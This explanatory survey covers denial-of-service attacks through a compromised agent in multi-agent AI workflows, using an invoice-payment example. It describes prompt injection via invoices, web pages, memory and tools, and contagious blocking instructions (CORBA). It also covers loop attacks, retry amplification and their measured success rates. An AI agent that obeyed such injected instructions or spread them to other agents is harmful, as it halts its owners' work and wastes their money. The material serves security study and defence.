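# Denial-of-service attacks through one compromised agent in a multi-agent workflow

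## Agents, workflows and how one of them is compromised

In a denial-of-service attack through a compromised agent, the attacker gains control of one AI agent in a group that shares a job. The attacker then uses that agent to stop the job, slow it until the result comes too late, or make it cost more than it is worth. Microsoft's AI Red Team counts any loss of confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correct data and behaviour) or availability as a security failure. Denial of service is an attack on availability, which is whether a system does its work when somebody needs it. In a classic denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a server with requests from outside, whereas a compromised agent is already inside the system and the other agents routinely act on its messages.

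An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and exchanges messages. A tool is any function that the surrounding software can run for the model, such as a database search or a bank transfer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, the software carries out the planned action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. The owner's instructions, documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents all reach the model in the same form, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow and which are only material to work on. Most of the attacks below depend on this.

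A workflow is a job divided among several agents whose steps depend on one another. Reid and colleagues instead use the word for language-model programs that lack the loop and so do not count as agents. The orchestrator is the agent or program that hands out the tasks and collects the results.

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through six agents. The intake agent gathers invoices from email and a supplier portal. The extraction agent pulls out the supplier's name, the amount, the bank details and the due date. The verification agent compares these with the purchase order and the contract, the payment agent schedules the transfer, and the reporting agent records the outcome in the accounts. The sixth agent, the orchestrator, gives each of the others its task and forwards the result to the next agent. The five specialists never write to one another directly.

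A workflow's topology is the pattern of which agents may send messages to which others. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compares three common topologies. In a star, all messages pass through a central orchestrator. In a chain, each agent receives the previous agent's output, in a fixed order. In a mesh, agents message each other without a central orchestrator. The invoice system sends its messages in a star, but its work still runs in sequence, because no agent can verify an invoice before extraction has finished. The topology and the order of the work affect an attack in different ways.

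*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that spread from agent to agent, represents the topology as a graph $T = (A, E)$, where $A$ is the set of agents and $E \subseteq A \times A$ is the set of permitted links. One agent can reach another if a path of links leads from the first to the second. In the invoice star, where messages flow both ways, every agent can reach every other in at most two steps. If the company had instead built a one-way chain from intake to reporting, a malicious message from verification could reach only payment and reporting. Intake and extraction would not receive it, but their work would still be wasted because all of it ends at verification. So the topology limits how far an instruction can spread, but it does not limit the damage in the same way.

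Systems like this are on sale but not yet common. The invoicing assistant in SAP's *Autonomous Spend* coordinates specialised agents, one of which extracts invoice data from PDFs and images. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that deliberate coordination among several agents was still rare inside organisations, with coding tools the main exception. Customer-facing systems did chain agents together, but usually with a single hand-off and often with only one agent active at a time. The invoice example is therefore somewhat ahead of typical practice.

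### The routes in

The easiest way to take over an agent is to put instructions in something it will read, which is called prompt injection. An invoice is well suited to this because the system exists to take in documents from outsiders. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit community for software security, describes a similar system for employee expense claims, in which text inside a submitted document causes the agent to approve large sums without checks. The aim in that example is fraud, but an attacker could use the same method to cause an outage.

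Such instructions can spread beyond the agent that first reads them. In *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of working demonstrations by the security firm Trail of Bits, an orchestrator asks a browsing agent to summarise a web page. The page's content leads the browsing agent to hand a task to a second agent that can run code, and the second agent runs the attacker's program without visiting the page. The researchers who discovered this kind of attack found that it worked even where the individual agents had strong defences against prompt injection, and even where an agent explicitly recognised the text as unsafe. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) uses a separate term, prompt infection, for malicious instructions that arise inside the system, for instance through another agent.

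There is some evidence that agents are easier to compromise through other agents than from outside. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study in which direct prompt injection succeeded 41.2% of the time, malicious text planted in a searchable document store 52.9%, and attacks that exploited one agent's trust in another 82.4%. Trust here means only that the receiving agent acts on a message without checking it. These rates don't measure how much work stopped after a successful attack.

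Many agents store notes between sessions, so a note planted by an attacker keeps influencing the agent after the document that carried it is gone. In one of the Trail of Bits demonstrations, a web page causes the browsing agent to save a false user preference, and the agent acts on that preference later, while handling a different page. An operator who examined only the second page would miss the cause. OWASP describes a slower variant that needs no hidden instruction, in which the attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims until an agent that adapts to past cases treats them as normal.

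Tools can compromise an agent in a similar way, because their output goes straight back to the model. Trail of Bits built a tool whose name suggested that it handled search results safely. It behaved properly until particular content triggered it, and then it added malicious instructions to its output. Testing it on ordinary material beforehand would probably not have revealed the problem.

An attacker can also tamper with the software underlying an agent, such as the model itself, a code library, a stored prompt template or an update to the framework. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes a scenario much like the invoice example. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on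 that agent's output. An attacker then compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's rights, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action in them.

The last route is to bypass the agent by stealing the secret key or token it uses to prove its identity to other agents and services. The attacker can then act in the agent's name. The Directorate's guidance attributes this problem to keys that never change, keys that several agents share, and poor storage.

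### Stealing an identity and steering its holder

An agent identity is the credential by which other agents and services recognise an agent and grant it rights. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates three functions: identification gives each agent its own name, authentication verifies that whoever uses the name is entitled to it, and authorisation determines what the holder of the name may do. The draft covers prompt injection under a separate heading from authentication.

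Suppose a thief copies the verification agent's key. OWASP gives the example of a long-lived token left in badly configured cloud storage. The thief can now send requests directly to the company's services, bypassing the agent and any safeguards in its model or instructions. To stop this, the company can cancel the key and issue a new one to the real verification agent, which nobody has altered and which can then go back to work. There may also be a clue to the theft, since the real agent was probably running all along and two senders were using one name.

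The attacker could instead leave the key alone and steer the verification agent through a poisoned document. The agent still signs its messages with its own key, appears in the company's register of approved agents and passes every authentication check. The checks are working correctly, because they establish who sent a message, and the verification agent did send it. Stronger cryptography would not help. In the strict sense, "compromised agent" refers to this second case: an agent with a valid identity whose behaviour an attacker steers.

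Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Security of Internet of Agents*. They list identity forgery and impersonation separately from what they call intent deception, in which an agent gains access by stating a legitimate purpose and then does something else. Unlike their deceptive agent, which is malicious from the start, a steered agent may have worked well for months, so checking its past record would not help much either.

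Authorisation does better than authentication against a steered agent, but mostly against theft and fraud. Security engineers call an agent that an outsider manipulates into using its rights on the outsider's behalf a "confused deputy", and the standard advice is to give each agent as few rights as possible. A verification agent that cannot move money cannot be tricked into moving it. But it can block the workflow using only the rights its job requires. It must be able to send messages to the orchestrator, take time over a check and reject an invoice, and each of these is enough to do harm. Removing the agent's identity stops the attacker, but it also stops every invoice from being paid, which completes the denial of service unless the company has a replacement ready.

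### What the attacker knows, controls and wants

The attacker controls what one agent sends and when, how many tool calls it makes, and what it writes to any memory the agents share. The attacker does not control the other agents' models, the orchestrator's code, the network or anyone else's keys. Published studies make roughly these assumptions, with variations. Zhou and colleagues start each trial of their main experiments from one agent picked at random, so their attacker cannot choose the weakest spot. Hagag and colleagues study a malicious user who supplies harmful tasks in plain language and cannot touch the models' weights or the system's code. In *OTora* (2026), a framework for testing agents against slow-down attacks, the attacker exploits agents' trust in tool output and in observations of their environment.

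The attacker doesn't need to know much about the workflow. An instruction that each agent passes to its neighbours spreads without the attacker having to map the topology first. With more knowledge, the attack takes less effort and is harder to detect. The attacker can learn from the order of the steps which agent has no substitute, and from the deadlines how much delay is enough. Some of this is visible from outside. For example, a supplier to the invoice company knows when its payments usually arrive and what a rejection looks like. The worst case is an attacker who steers the orchestrator, because in a star topology the other five agents receive work only through it.

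The attack can have three results. The work may halt, so that no invoice gets paid. It may degrade, so that invoices go through late or only some go through. Or it may finish on time at an unacceptable cost. Suppose, for example, that 400 invoices arrive each day and the verification agent checks them one at a time, at one minute and five cents each. The day's work takes under seven hours and costs $20. If the attack makes each check take five minutes, the day's work takes more than 33 hours, and the queue grows every day until somebody intervenes. If the company runs more copies of the agent to keep up, and each check now costs two dollars, the queue disappears but the bill rises to $800 a day.

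Three mechanisms produce these results, and any of them can lead to more than one.

The first is contagious blocking, in which a blocked agent passes the blocking instruction to others. Zhou and colleagues call an agent blocked when, from some point on, it always gives the same useless response. Because that response contains the blocking instruction, every agent reachable from the first should end up blocked after a finite number of steps. In the invoice system, the verification agent returns the instruction to the orchestrator instead of a verdict, and the orchestrator passes it to the other four agents.

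The second is exhaustion, in which one agent uses up time or resources that the whole workflow needs. The attacker in *OTora* leaves the agent's answers correct but increases its reasoning and tool calls until it exceeds its limits on time or cost, so checking the answers would not reveal the attack. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, notes that many frameworks make agents wait for one another, so exhausting one agent can deny service to the entire network. Overload can also occur without an attacker. The Australian guidance describes a small orchestration flaw that makes agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until they strain system resources. In the invoice system, the verification agent compares each invoice with every contract on file and reaches the right verdict, but delays the payment past its due date.

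The third is the loss of a required step, in which an agent returns nothing that the next one can use. This can happen without contagion or overload, even when all the other agents work as designed. In the invoice system, the extraction agent delivers well-formatted records with the wrong bank details, the verification agent correctly rejects every one, and the payment agent has nothing to pay.

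## What denial-of-service and fault-tolerance theory predicts

Security engineers have long studied attacks on availability, and distributed computing researchers have worked out how a group of machines can keep working when some of them misbehave. Both fields dealt with conventional software, so their results apply to a workflow with a compromised agent only where their assumptions hold.

### Four older attacks

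| Attack | Who attacks | What runs out | Does authentication help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flood | Outsiders, often with many machines | Bandwidth, open connections | Yes, the target can discard strangers' traffic, though each check costs something |
| Algorithmic complexity attack | Anyone who may submit input | Processor time | Only if it stops the attacker from submitting input |
| Router that drops traffic | A member of the network | Nothing, but a path disappears | No, the router's identity is genuine |
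| Account lockout | Anyone who knows a username | The owner's login attempts | No, the login check does the damage |
| Compromised agent | A member of the workflow | Time, money or a step with no substitute | No, the agent's identity is genuine |

A network flood overwhelms its target with traffic. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow down machine-learning systems, lists rate limits, filters and spare capacity as the usual countermeasures. These defenses work poorly against an attack that sends little traffic.

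An algorithmic complexity attack uses a small amount of input to make a program do a large amount of work. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, targeted hash tables, which programs use to look things up quickly. A hash table uses a formula to assign each item to a bucket, and lookups are fast as long as the items spread evenly over the buckets. An attacker who knows the formula can choose items that all land in one bucket, so the program must compare each new item with every item already there. Inserting $n$ items then takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or about four billion for 90,000 items. When Crosby and Wallach loaded 90,000 short strings into Perl, strings that all landed in one bucket took 6,506 seconds, almost two hours, while strings that did not took under two seconds. They also attacked Bro, a network intrusion detector. With 16 kilobits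 of traffic a second, less than a dial-up modem carries, they made Bro drop as much as 71% of the packets it should have inspected.

Programmers can fix this weakness by having the program pick its hash formula at random when it starts, so that nobody can predict which items will collide. An agent has no equivalent fix, because how much it reasons and uses tools is meant to depend on what it reads. The exhaustion mechanism is a kind of algorithmic complexity attack, in which one ordinary-looking input causes a disproportionate amount of work. Gu and colleagues treat slow-down attacks on models as a special case of this attack.

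The router resembles a compromised agent more closely in another respect, because it attacks from inside. Routers forward one another's packets, and one that an attacker controls can accept packets and discard them. Authentication keeps outsiders from posing as routers but doesn't stop a legitimate router that has been compromised. Networks often survive because packets can take another route. The invoice company has only one verification agent, so its work can't be rerouted.

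Attackers can use a protective measure to deny service. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker who knows only the username can keep the owner out by entering wrong passwords. A workflow can be attacked in the same way. If the extraction agent supplies wrong bank details, the verification agent will correctly reject every invoice. Gu and colleagues mention a machine-learning version, in which an attacker repeatedly triggers refusals from some systems that decline to answer when a checker cannot certify the result. A control that suspends any agent under suspicion might have the same weakness if an attacker can make a healthy agent look compromised.

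### Byzantine faults and the $3f+1$ rule

A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way, including maliciously, as a compromised agent can. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, and some of them may be traitors. The problem reduces to one in which a commander sends an order to the other generals, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must act on the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

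Three generals cannot do this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from Lieutenant B that the commander said "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and A receives the same messages in both cases. Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on what the commander said, then takes the majority of three reports, one direct and two from the other lieutenants. If one lieutenant lies, the other two reports are still right. If the commander lies, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating $f$ traitors takes at least $3f+1$ generals, so tolerating two takes seven.

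With unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are, because no lieutenant can alter the commander's signed order to misreport it. A traitor can still send nothing, so the algorithms need a way to detect a missing message. In practice this means a time-out, which requires a known limit on how long an honest participant takes to produce and deliver a message. If no order arrives in time, the lieutenant uses a default order, which Lamport and colleagues set to "retreat".

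The time a language-model agent needs varies with the job, so any time limit is a guess. The invoice company also has no harmless default. If the verification agent returns no verdict, the company can hold the payment, which completes the denial of service, or pay anyway and risk fraud.

### Why a workflow rarely satisfies the rule

Computer systems apply this theory through replication, in which several processors, called replicas, compute the same result and take a majority vote. Lamport and colleagues knew of no other way to make a computer system reliable, apart from building it with parts that never fail. The same arithmetic explains why four replicas tolerate one fault. Whoever collects the answers can't wait for more than three, because the faulty replica may never reply. But the missing answer might belong to an honest replica that is just slow, so one of the three received may be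 false. The two honest answers would still outvote it.

Agents in a workflow do different jobs. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes the multi-agent design as a coordinator that routes subtasks to specialised agents. One of the software-writing systems covered in *From Thinker to Society* has agents acting as product manager, architect, engineer and tester. The invoice company has six agents, more than the four needed to tolerate one compromised agent, but no two of them do the same work. If the verification agent lies or stalls, no other agent can outvote it. To tolerate one compromised agent in every role, the company would need four copies of each, 24 agents in all, and verification alone would cost $80 a day instead of $20.

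In a star topology, three copies of a role could be enough to tolerate one compromised copy. If the orchestrator is an ordinary program that no attacker can compromise, it can send the same invoice to three verification agents and accept any verdict that two of them return. A fourth copy becomes necessary when the copies must also agree among themselves on what input they received. The three-copy design gives no protection if an attacker compromises the orchestrator, because it relies entirely on the orchestrator being trustworthy.

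Replication also assumes that only a few copies fail at once. Four verification agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned invoice may all follow the hidden instruction, and the rule's guarantee no longer holds once more than one of the four is faulty. Using different models should help to the extent that an instruction that works on one fails on the others. Majority voting also relies on working replicas producing the same output from the same input, but two language-model agents will often word the same finding differently. This matters less for a verdict of "accept" or "reject" than for a written report.

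Voting also cannot repair a bad input. Lamport and colleagues note that agreement ensures every processor uses the same sensor reading, but a faulty sensor's reading may still be meaningless. Similarly, four honest verification agents would all reject an invoice that arrived with the wrong bank details.

### Provably correct and still unusable

Even if the company paid for enough replicas, the two properties researchers usually prove about a replicated service would not limit delays. Safety means that the working replicas never diverge, and liveness means that every request eventually goes through, provided the network works properly.

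*Prime* (Amir, Coan and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise in which testers attacked Steward, a replicated system the researchers had built. Steward maintained safety and liveness throughout, but in one test it ran at 20% of its potential speed. After studying the attack, the researchers found that they could slow the system to about 1%. They called the cause a Byzantine performance failure, in which a participant sends correct messages slowly, but not slowly enough to trigger a time-out.

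Amir and colleagues' main example is PBFT, a standard protocol in which an elected leader puts incoming requests in order and the other servers watch the leader. Each of those servers times only the oldest request in its queue, so a malicious leader can keep its position while processing only one request per server per time-out. With seven servers and a time-out of 0.3 seconds, that allows about 23 requests a second. Amir and colleagues measured fewer than 30 under attack, compared with nearly 850 without it. With the default time-out of five seconds, they measured two requests a second under attack. Timing every request would not solve the problem, because a server with a long enough queue would then vote out an honest leader too.

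An outside attacker can help an inside one. PBFT doubles its time-out whenever the servers replace a leader and has no rule for shortening it again. If a network flood forces several replacements and stops just as a compromised server becomes leader, that server starts with a very long time-out.

Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, tested several such protocols, configured where possible to tolerate one faulty server. When the leader delayed its messages by one millisecond, PBFT's throughput fell from 61,710 requests a second to 5,041. A delay of 100 milliseconds reduced it to 1,097 and was still too short to make the other servers replace the leader.

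One faulty client did more damage than the slow leader. It sent requests with authentication codes that passed the check at the leader but failed at every other server. The other servers responded by replacing one leader after another, and throughput fell to zero. According to the protocol's specification, other clients should have made some progress between replacements, but the researchers never saw the experiment finish. As with account lockout, the step meant to protect the system stopped it. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, the project's slides by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, also reports that a faulty replica that was not the leader cut PBFT's throughput from about 62,000 operations a second to 250. An attacker inside a workflow would often be steering an ordinary member like that replica.

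Prime (Amir and colleagues) and Aardvark (Clement and colleagues) both fixed the problem of slow leaders by judging the leader on speed. In Prime, the servers use current network delays to work out how fast a leader ought to be, and the system still handled about 400 requests a second under attack. Aardvark first requires each new leader to reach 90% of the best recent throughput, then raises the requirement until the leader falls short and is replaced. Without faults, Aardvark handles 38,667 requests a second, fewer than PBFT, but it stayed above 37,000 with a slow leader.

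An agent is harder to judge this way. The requests in these tests were much alike, whereas one supplier's contract may run to two pages and another's to two hundred. A slow check may also be a careful one. Gu and colleagues note that a hard but honest input can use as many resources as a hostile one. So the company would probably set a loose limit, and the attacker can use all of it. If verification normally takes one minute and the orchestrator gives up after ten, a compromised verification agent can make nearly every check take almost ten times as long without exceeding the limit.

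### One slow manager

*From Thinker to Society* applies the same concern to frameworks that make agents wait for one another. It argues that if an attacker exhausts the resources of the manager, an orchestrator that is itself an agent, the manager takes much longer to answer, every agent that depends on it waits, and the throughput of the whole network falls to zero. The survey describes this attack as needing very little effort, but does not back its argument with an experiment.

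"Zero" is too strong unless the manager stops answering altogether. Gu and colleagues give a simple model of how a delay in one stage affects the whole. Suppose a job normally takes time $T$, one stage accounts for a share $s$ of that time, and an attack makes the stage $A$ times slower. If the stages run one after another, the whole job becomes $1 + s(A-1)$ times slower, and it misses a deadline $D$ only if

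$$A > 1 + \frac{D/T - 1}{s}.$$

Suppose an invoice takes five minutes from intake to reporting, the orchestrator accounts for half a minute of that, and the company wants each invoice finished within an hour. Then $s = 0.1$ and $D/T = 12$, and the orchestrator would have to become 111 times slower before an invoice ran late. If it became ten times slower, the invoice would take nine and a half minutes. Measurements show the same kind of dilution. In one attack that Gu and colleagues describe, on the camera system of a self-driving car, a single stage became about 454 times slower but the whole pipeline became only 28 times slower.

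But the formula covers a single invoice and leaves out the queue. Four hundred invoices a day is one every 3.6 minutes. An orchestrator that handles one invoice at a time and has become ten times slower needs five minutes for each, so every invoice waits 1.4 minutes longer than the one before it. Invoices that arrive a little over two hours into the attack miss the one-hour deadline, and the backlog keeps growing. The system still processes 288 invoices a day, but soon all of them are late. A backlog starts to build once the orchestrator is more than 7.2 times slower than normal.

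The survey's conclusion therefore survives in a weaker form, and the backlog causes more of the harm than the waiting. Gu and colleagues list such accumulation among six conditions that decide whether a slow component brings down the system around it. Some of the others limit the attack. A cap on output length, for instance, also limits how slow a single model call can become. An existing time-out turns delay into lost work, which may be no better. When researchers added standard protections to a pipeline of several models, either throughput collapsed or the pipeline discarded 96.7% of its data. Sharing a service between users makes the attack worse. In one experiment, an attack roughly doubled the demand on a shared service that was already close to capacity, and the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users' requests grew between 2.3 and 12.8 times. These results come from vision systems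 and shared servers, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect among agents.

The argument also depends on whether the other agents have to wait. In the invoice star they do, once they finish the work they have already received, because the specialists never write to one another. Reid and colleagues found that many deployed systems have only one agent active at a time, so all the others wait. The argument would not hold for a design that hands out work in batches or lets a second orchestrator take over. *From Thinker to Society* also cites evidence that hierarchies withstand faulty agents better than chains do, because a manager can catch its subordinates' mistakes. However, that evidence concerns wrong answers rather than delays, and the other agents still have to wait for a manager that checks every answer.

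### Retries that multiply

Software usually retries a request that times out, so a time-out can add to the load. When several layers of a system retry, one request at the top can produce as many attempts at the bottom as the product of the attempts at each layer, according to *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large services.

Suppose the company's accounting program asks the orchestrator to process an invoice and tries up to four times. On each try, the orchestrator assigns the check to the verification agent up to four times. On each assignment, the surrounding software calls the agent's model up to four times if the reply is in the wrong format. A compromised verification agent that always replies in the wrong format then causes

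$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

model calls for one invoice. At one minute and five cents a call, the invoice takes 64 minutes and costs $3.20 before the accounting program gives up. For 400 invoices the bill is $1,280 a day instead of $20, and the company has paid none of them.

A company that tested its workflow with occasional random errors might never notice this problem. If each call fails independently with probability $q$, the expected number of calls is $(1-q^{64})/(1-q)$, because the nested retries amount to a sequence of up to 64 attempts that stops at the first success. That is about two calls when half of all calls fail and about ten when 90% fail. The workflow makes all 64 calls only if the failure persists, and a compromised agent can cause such a failure.

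Retries can also keep a system overloaded after the attack ends. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later on top of the usual 10,100, so it receives 10,200, then 10,300, although real demand hasn't changed. Even if demand then falls to 9,000, the server may not recover, because it is still processing requests that will fail. A company that removes the compromised agent may therefore find its workflow still overloaded until somebody also clears the retries. Quotas and circuit breakers are the usual controls for this.

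### How far a blocking instruction travels

A blocking instruction that agents pass along needs a different calculation. Every agent within reach of the first is exposed, but some will ignore the message. Suppose a blocked agent blocks each of its neighbours with probability 0.9, independently for each link. An agent $d$ links away, along a single path, then ends up blocked with probability $0.9^d$. The 0.9 is only illustrative, and Zhou and colleagues' experiments measured rates for several topologies.

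For a chain of six agents entered at one end, the average share of blocked agents is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^5}{6} = \frac{4.69}{6} \approx 78\%.$$

In a star entered at a leaf, meaning any agent other than the central one, the instruction must get through the centre, and the other four leaves are then only two links from the start:

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 4 \times 0.9^2}{6} = \frac{5.14}{6} \approx 86\%.$$

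An instruction that enters a star at its centre blocks 92% of the agents on average. In a mesh, the instruction has so many routes that the average exceeds 99.9%. The chance that all six agents are blocked is the same for the chain and the star, at $0.9^5$ or 59%, because both have five links and the instruction must cross all of them.

The weakest assumption here is that links succeed or fail independently. If all six agents run on the same model, a message that blocks one will probably block the others, and a message that fails once will probably keep failing. In the extreme case, where a message blocks either every agent or none after the first, the average share of agents blocked is 92% for both the chain and the star, and the chance of losing all six rises from 59% to 90%. Repetition also increases the damage. If a blocked agent sends the instruction twice, and the two tries are independent,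 each link succeeds 99% of the time and the chain's average rises from 78% to almost 98%.

These averages don't measure the lost work, because payments stop as soon as the first agent is blocked. The spread matters more for the repair. If the instruction never got past the first link, which happens 10% of the time in both the chain and the leaf-entered star, the company could resume payments at once with a clean spare for the first agent. Otherwise it also has to find and reset the other blocked agents before one of them passes the instruction back to the spare.

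## Experiments in which one agent blocks the others

How far a blocking instruction spreads depends on how often agents obey it and pass it on. Two research groups measured this, one with pairs of agents in 2024 and the other with whole systems in 2025. Others have since tested how well the results hold when agents have set roles, do real tasks or run on newer models.

### Loops and wrong actions

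In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents fail at ordinary tasks without asking them to do anything harmful. Their attacker could not see inside the model or the agent's code and knew only a few easily guessed actions the agent could take. An attacker could guess, for example, that an email agent can draft and send emails.

The experiments tested two kinds of disruption. In the first, the agent repeats an action until it reaches the maximum number of steps its software allows. Agents sometimes get stuck this way without any attacker, so the attack makes a common malfunction more frequent. In the second, the agent performs a harmless action unrelated to its task. One unnecessary email does little damage, but an agent that sends one in response to every request does none of its work and produces spam.

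Zhang and colleagues used a language model to generate the tools' replies, because connecting agents to hundreds of real tools would have been expensive. This emulator covered 144 tasks and more than 300 tools. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, agents failed 15.3% of the tasks without an attack, 26.4% when an injected instruction called for an irrelevant action and 59.4% when it called for a loop. The loop raised the failure rate from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. Attacks that only garbled or reworded the request mostly left the failure rate near normal. The researchers judged failure by each agent's own report of whether it had finished its task, and checked a random sample by hand.

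They also built two working agents, one that handles email through Gmail and one that analyses data in CSV files. Neither failed a task without an attack. When the attack was in the user's request, the loop stopped the Gmail agent in 90% of cases and the CSV agent in 85%, and the irrelevant action succeeded in 75% and 90%, respectively. But few users would sabotage their own agent. When the instruction was in an incoming email, the loop succeeded against the Gmail agent in 20% of cases and the irrelevant action in 60%. The CSV agent ignored every instruction hidden in a file, and attacks through the agents' memory failed on both. The failure rates above 80% therefore come from attacks in which the attacker can already tell the agent what to do, as somebody steering a compromised agent could. Attacks by an outsider who can only send emails or files succeeded less often.

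In the multi-agent tests, the attacker controlled one agent and tried to disrupt another that received its output. When one Gmail agent targeted another, the loop succeeded in 30% of cases and the irrelevant action in 50%. When the CSV agent targeted a Gmail agent, the rates were 80% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues correctly concluded that even an agent that resists an attack can spread it to weaker ones, but the CSV agent had resisted only instructions hidden in files. It usually obeyed instructions in the user's request, and in the multi-agent test the attacker controlled it directly. An agent's resistance to poisoned documents is therefore not evidence of what it will pass on once an attacker controls it.

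It is less clear how much the connection between the agents added. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend removing the interaction and checking whether the failure remains. By that test, the result for two Gmail agents seems to come mostly from the weakness of a single agent, since a lone Gmail agent reading a poisoned email failed at similar rates. The CSV agent's message made the Gmail agent loop four times as often as a poisoned email did, which suggests that agents give more weight to one another's output. However, the attacker also had more control over the text in that case, so the comparison does not isolate the effect. None of the tests measured whether the second agent went on to disrupt a third.

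### When an agent counts as blocked

Zhou and colleagues used an attack called CORBA ("contagious recursive blocking attack") to test whether disruption can spread through a whole system. They released the study as a preprint in February 2025 and published a revised version in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2026.

In their model, an attacker injects an instruction $P$ into one entry agent at time $t_m$. Write $a_i^t(P)$ for agent $i$'s response to $P$ at time $t$. The agent is blocked if

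$$a_i^t(P) = R \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_m,$$

where $R$ is a useless response that contains $P$ or makes the agent issue it again. Now let $\mathcal{R}(a_b)$ be the set of agents that a message can reach from the entry agent $a_b$. The whole system is blocked if, for every agent $a_r$ in $\mathcal{R}(a_b)$, there is a finite delay $\delta_r \ge 0$ such that

$$a_r^t(P) = R \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_m + \delta_r.$$

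The attack needs two properties to produce this state. The first, which Zhou and colleagues call self-sustainment, is that the agent's response makes it process the same instruction again on its next turn. They represent this as a link from the agent to itself, which the workflow may never use in normal operation. Without self-sustainment, an agent could give one useless response and then answer the next message normally. The second property, contagion, is that the response also carries the instruction to all the agent's neighbours, so the attacker has to act only once.

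The instruction looks harmless, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has little reason to refuse it. The monitors that Zhou and colleagues tried mostly let it through.

In the 2026 version, they call the resulting state denial of collaboration, a term that does not appear in the preprint. They say denial of service typically makes a single machine or service unavailable by using up its resources, whereas denial of collaboration disables the agents' joint work while each agent still appears to be running. If this happened at the invoice company, an operator who checked only whether each agent was responding would see six busy agents, even though no payments were being made.

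The distinction is useful for monitoring, but denial of collaboration is still a form of denial of service in the broad sense, because it makes the system unavailable. Resource use does not separate the two either, because Zhou and colleagues list excessive consumption among the effects of their attack. Their definition also covers only the state of the agents, not whether the job gets done. If only the verification agent got stuck and the other five kept responding normally, the company would pay no invoices, yet the system would not meet the definition of denial of collaboration.

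### How much of the system CORBA blocked

Zhou and colleagues built systems of three, five and ten agents in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks for multi-agent systems. In these first tests, the agents broadcast their messages and shared a chat history. They ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers ran each setting ten times and picked the entry agent at random each time.

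The experiments used two metrics. The proportional attack success rate is the share of agents that end up blocked, so 42 blocked agents in ten runs of a five-agent system give 84%. The peak blocking turn number is how many turns that share takes to reach its maximum. A low number can mean that the attack spread fast or that it stopped spreading almost at once.

The CORBA experiments also tested the loop attack from *Breaking Agents*, with an added request for other agents to join in. In the three-agent systems, CORBA blocked 84% of the agents and this older attack blocked 80%, averaged over the four models and two frameworks. Both blocked 100% with GPT-4o mini in both frameworks, and the older attack did better with Gemini, by 73% to 63% in AutoGen and 73% to 70% in Camel. The average difference grew with the number of agents. With ten, CORBA blocked 68% and the older attack 47%, although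 with Gemini in Camel the two were still nearly equal, at 54% and 53%.

In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they replaced with Qwen2.5-7B in the published version. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older attack matched or beat CORBA in all six broadcast settings. The largest gap was in AutoGen with five agents, where CORBA blocked 22% and the older attack blocked 74%. Replacing an ageing model is reasonable, but the dropped results show that CORBA's advantage depended on the model.

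In the broadcast tests, CORBA took an average of 1.6 turns to peak with three agents, 1.8 with five and 1.9 with ten. These averages were identical for every model and both frameworks, so they probably reflect the order in which the agents took turns more than anything the models did.

The researchers then restricted which agents each agent could message. Besides the chain and the star, they tested a cycle (a chain whose ends are joined), a tree (each agent has up to two others below it), and a random graph (each pair of agents is linked with a fixed probability). The ranges below cover the four models.

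| Topology | Blocked by CORBA | Blocked by the older attack | Turns for CORBA to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 92–98% | 72–85% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Cycle | 83–98% | 52–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Chain | 77–88% | 43–47% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Random graph | 67–75% | 35–57% | 6.0–6.3 |

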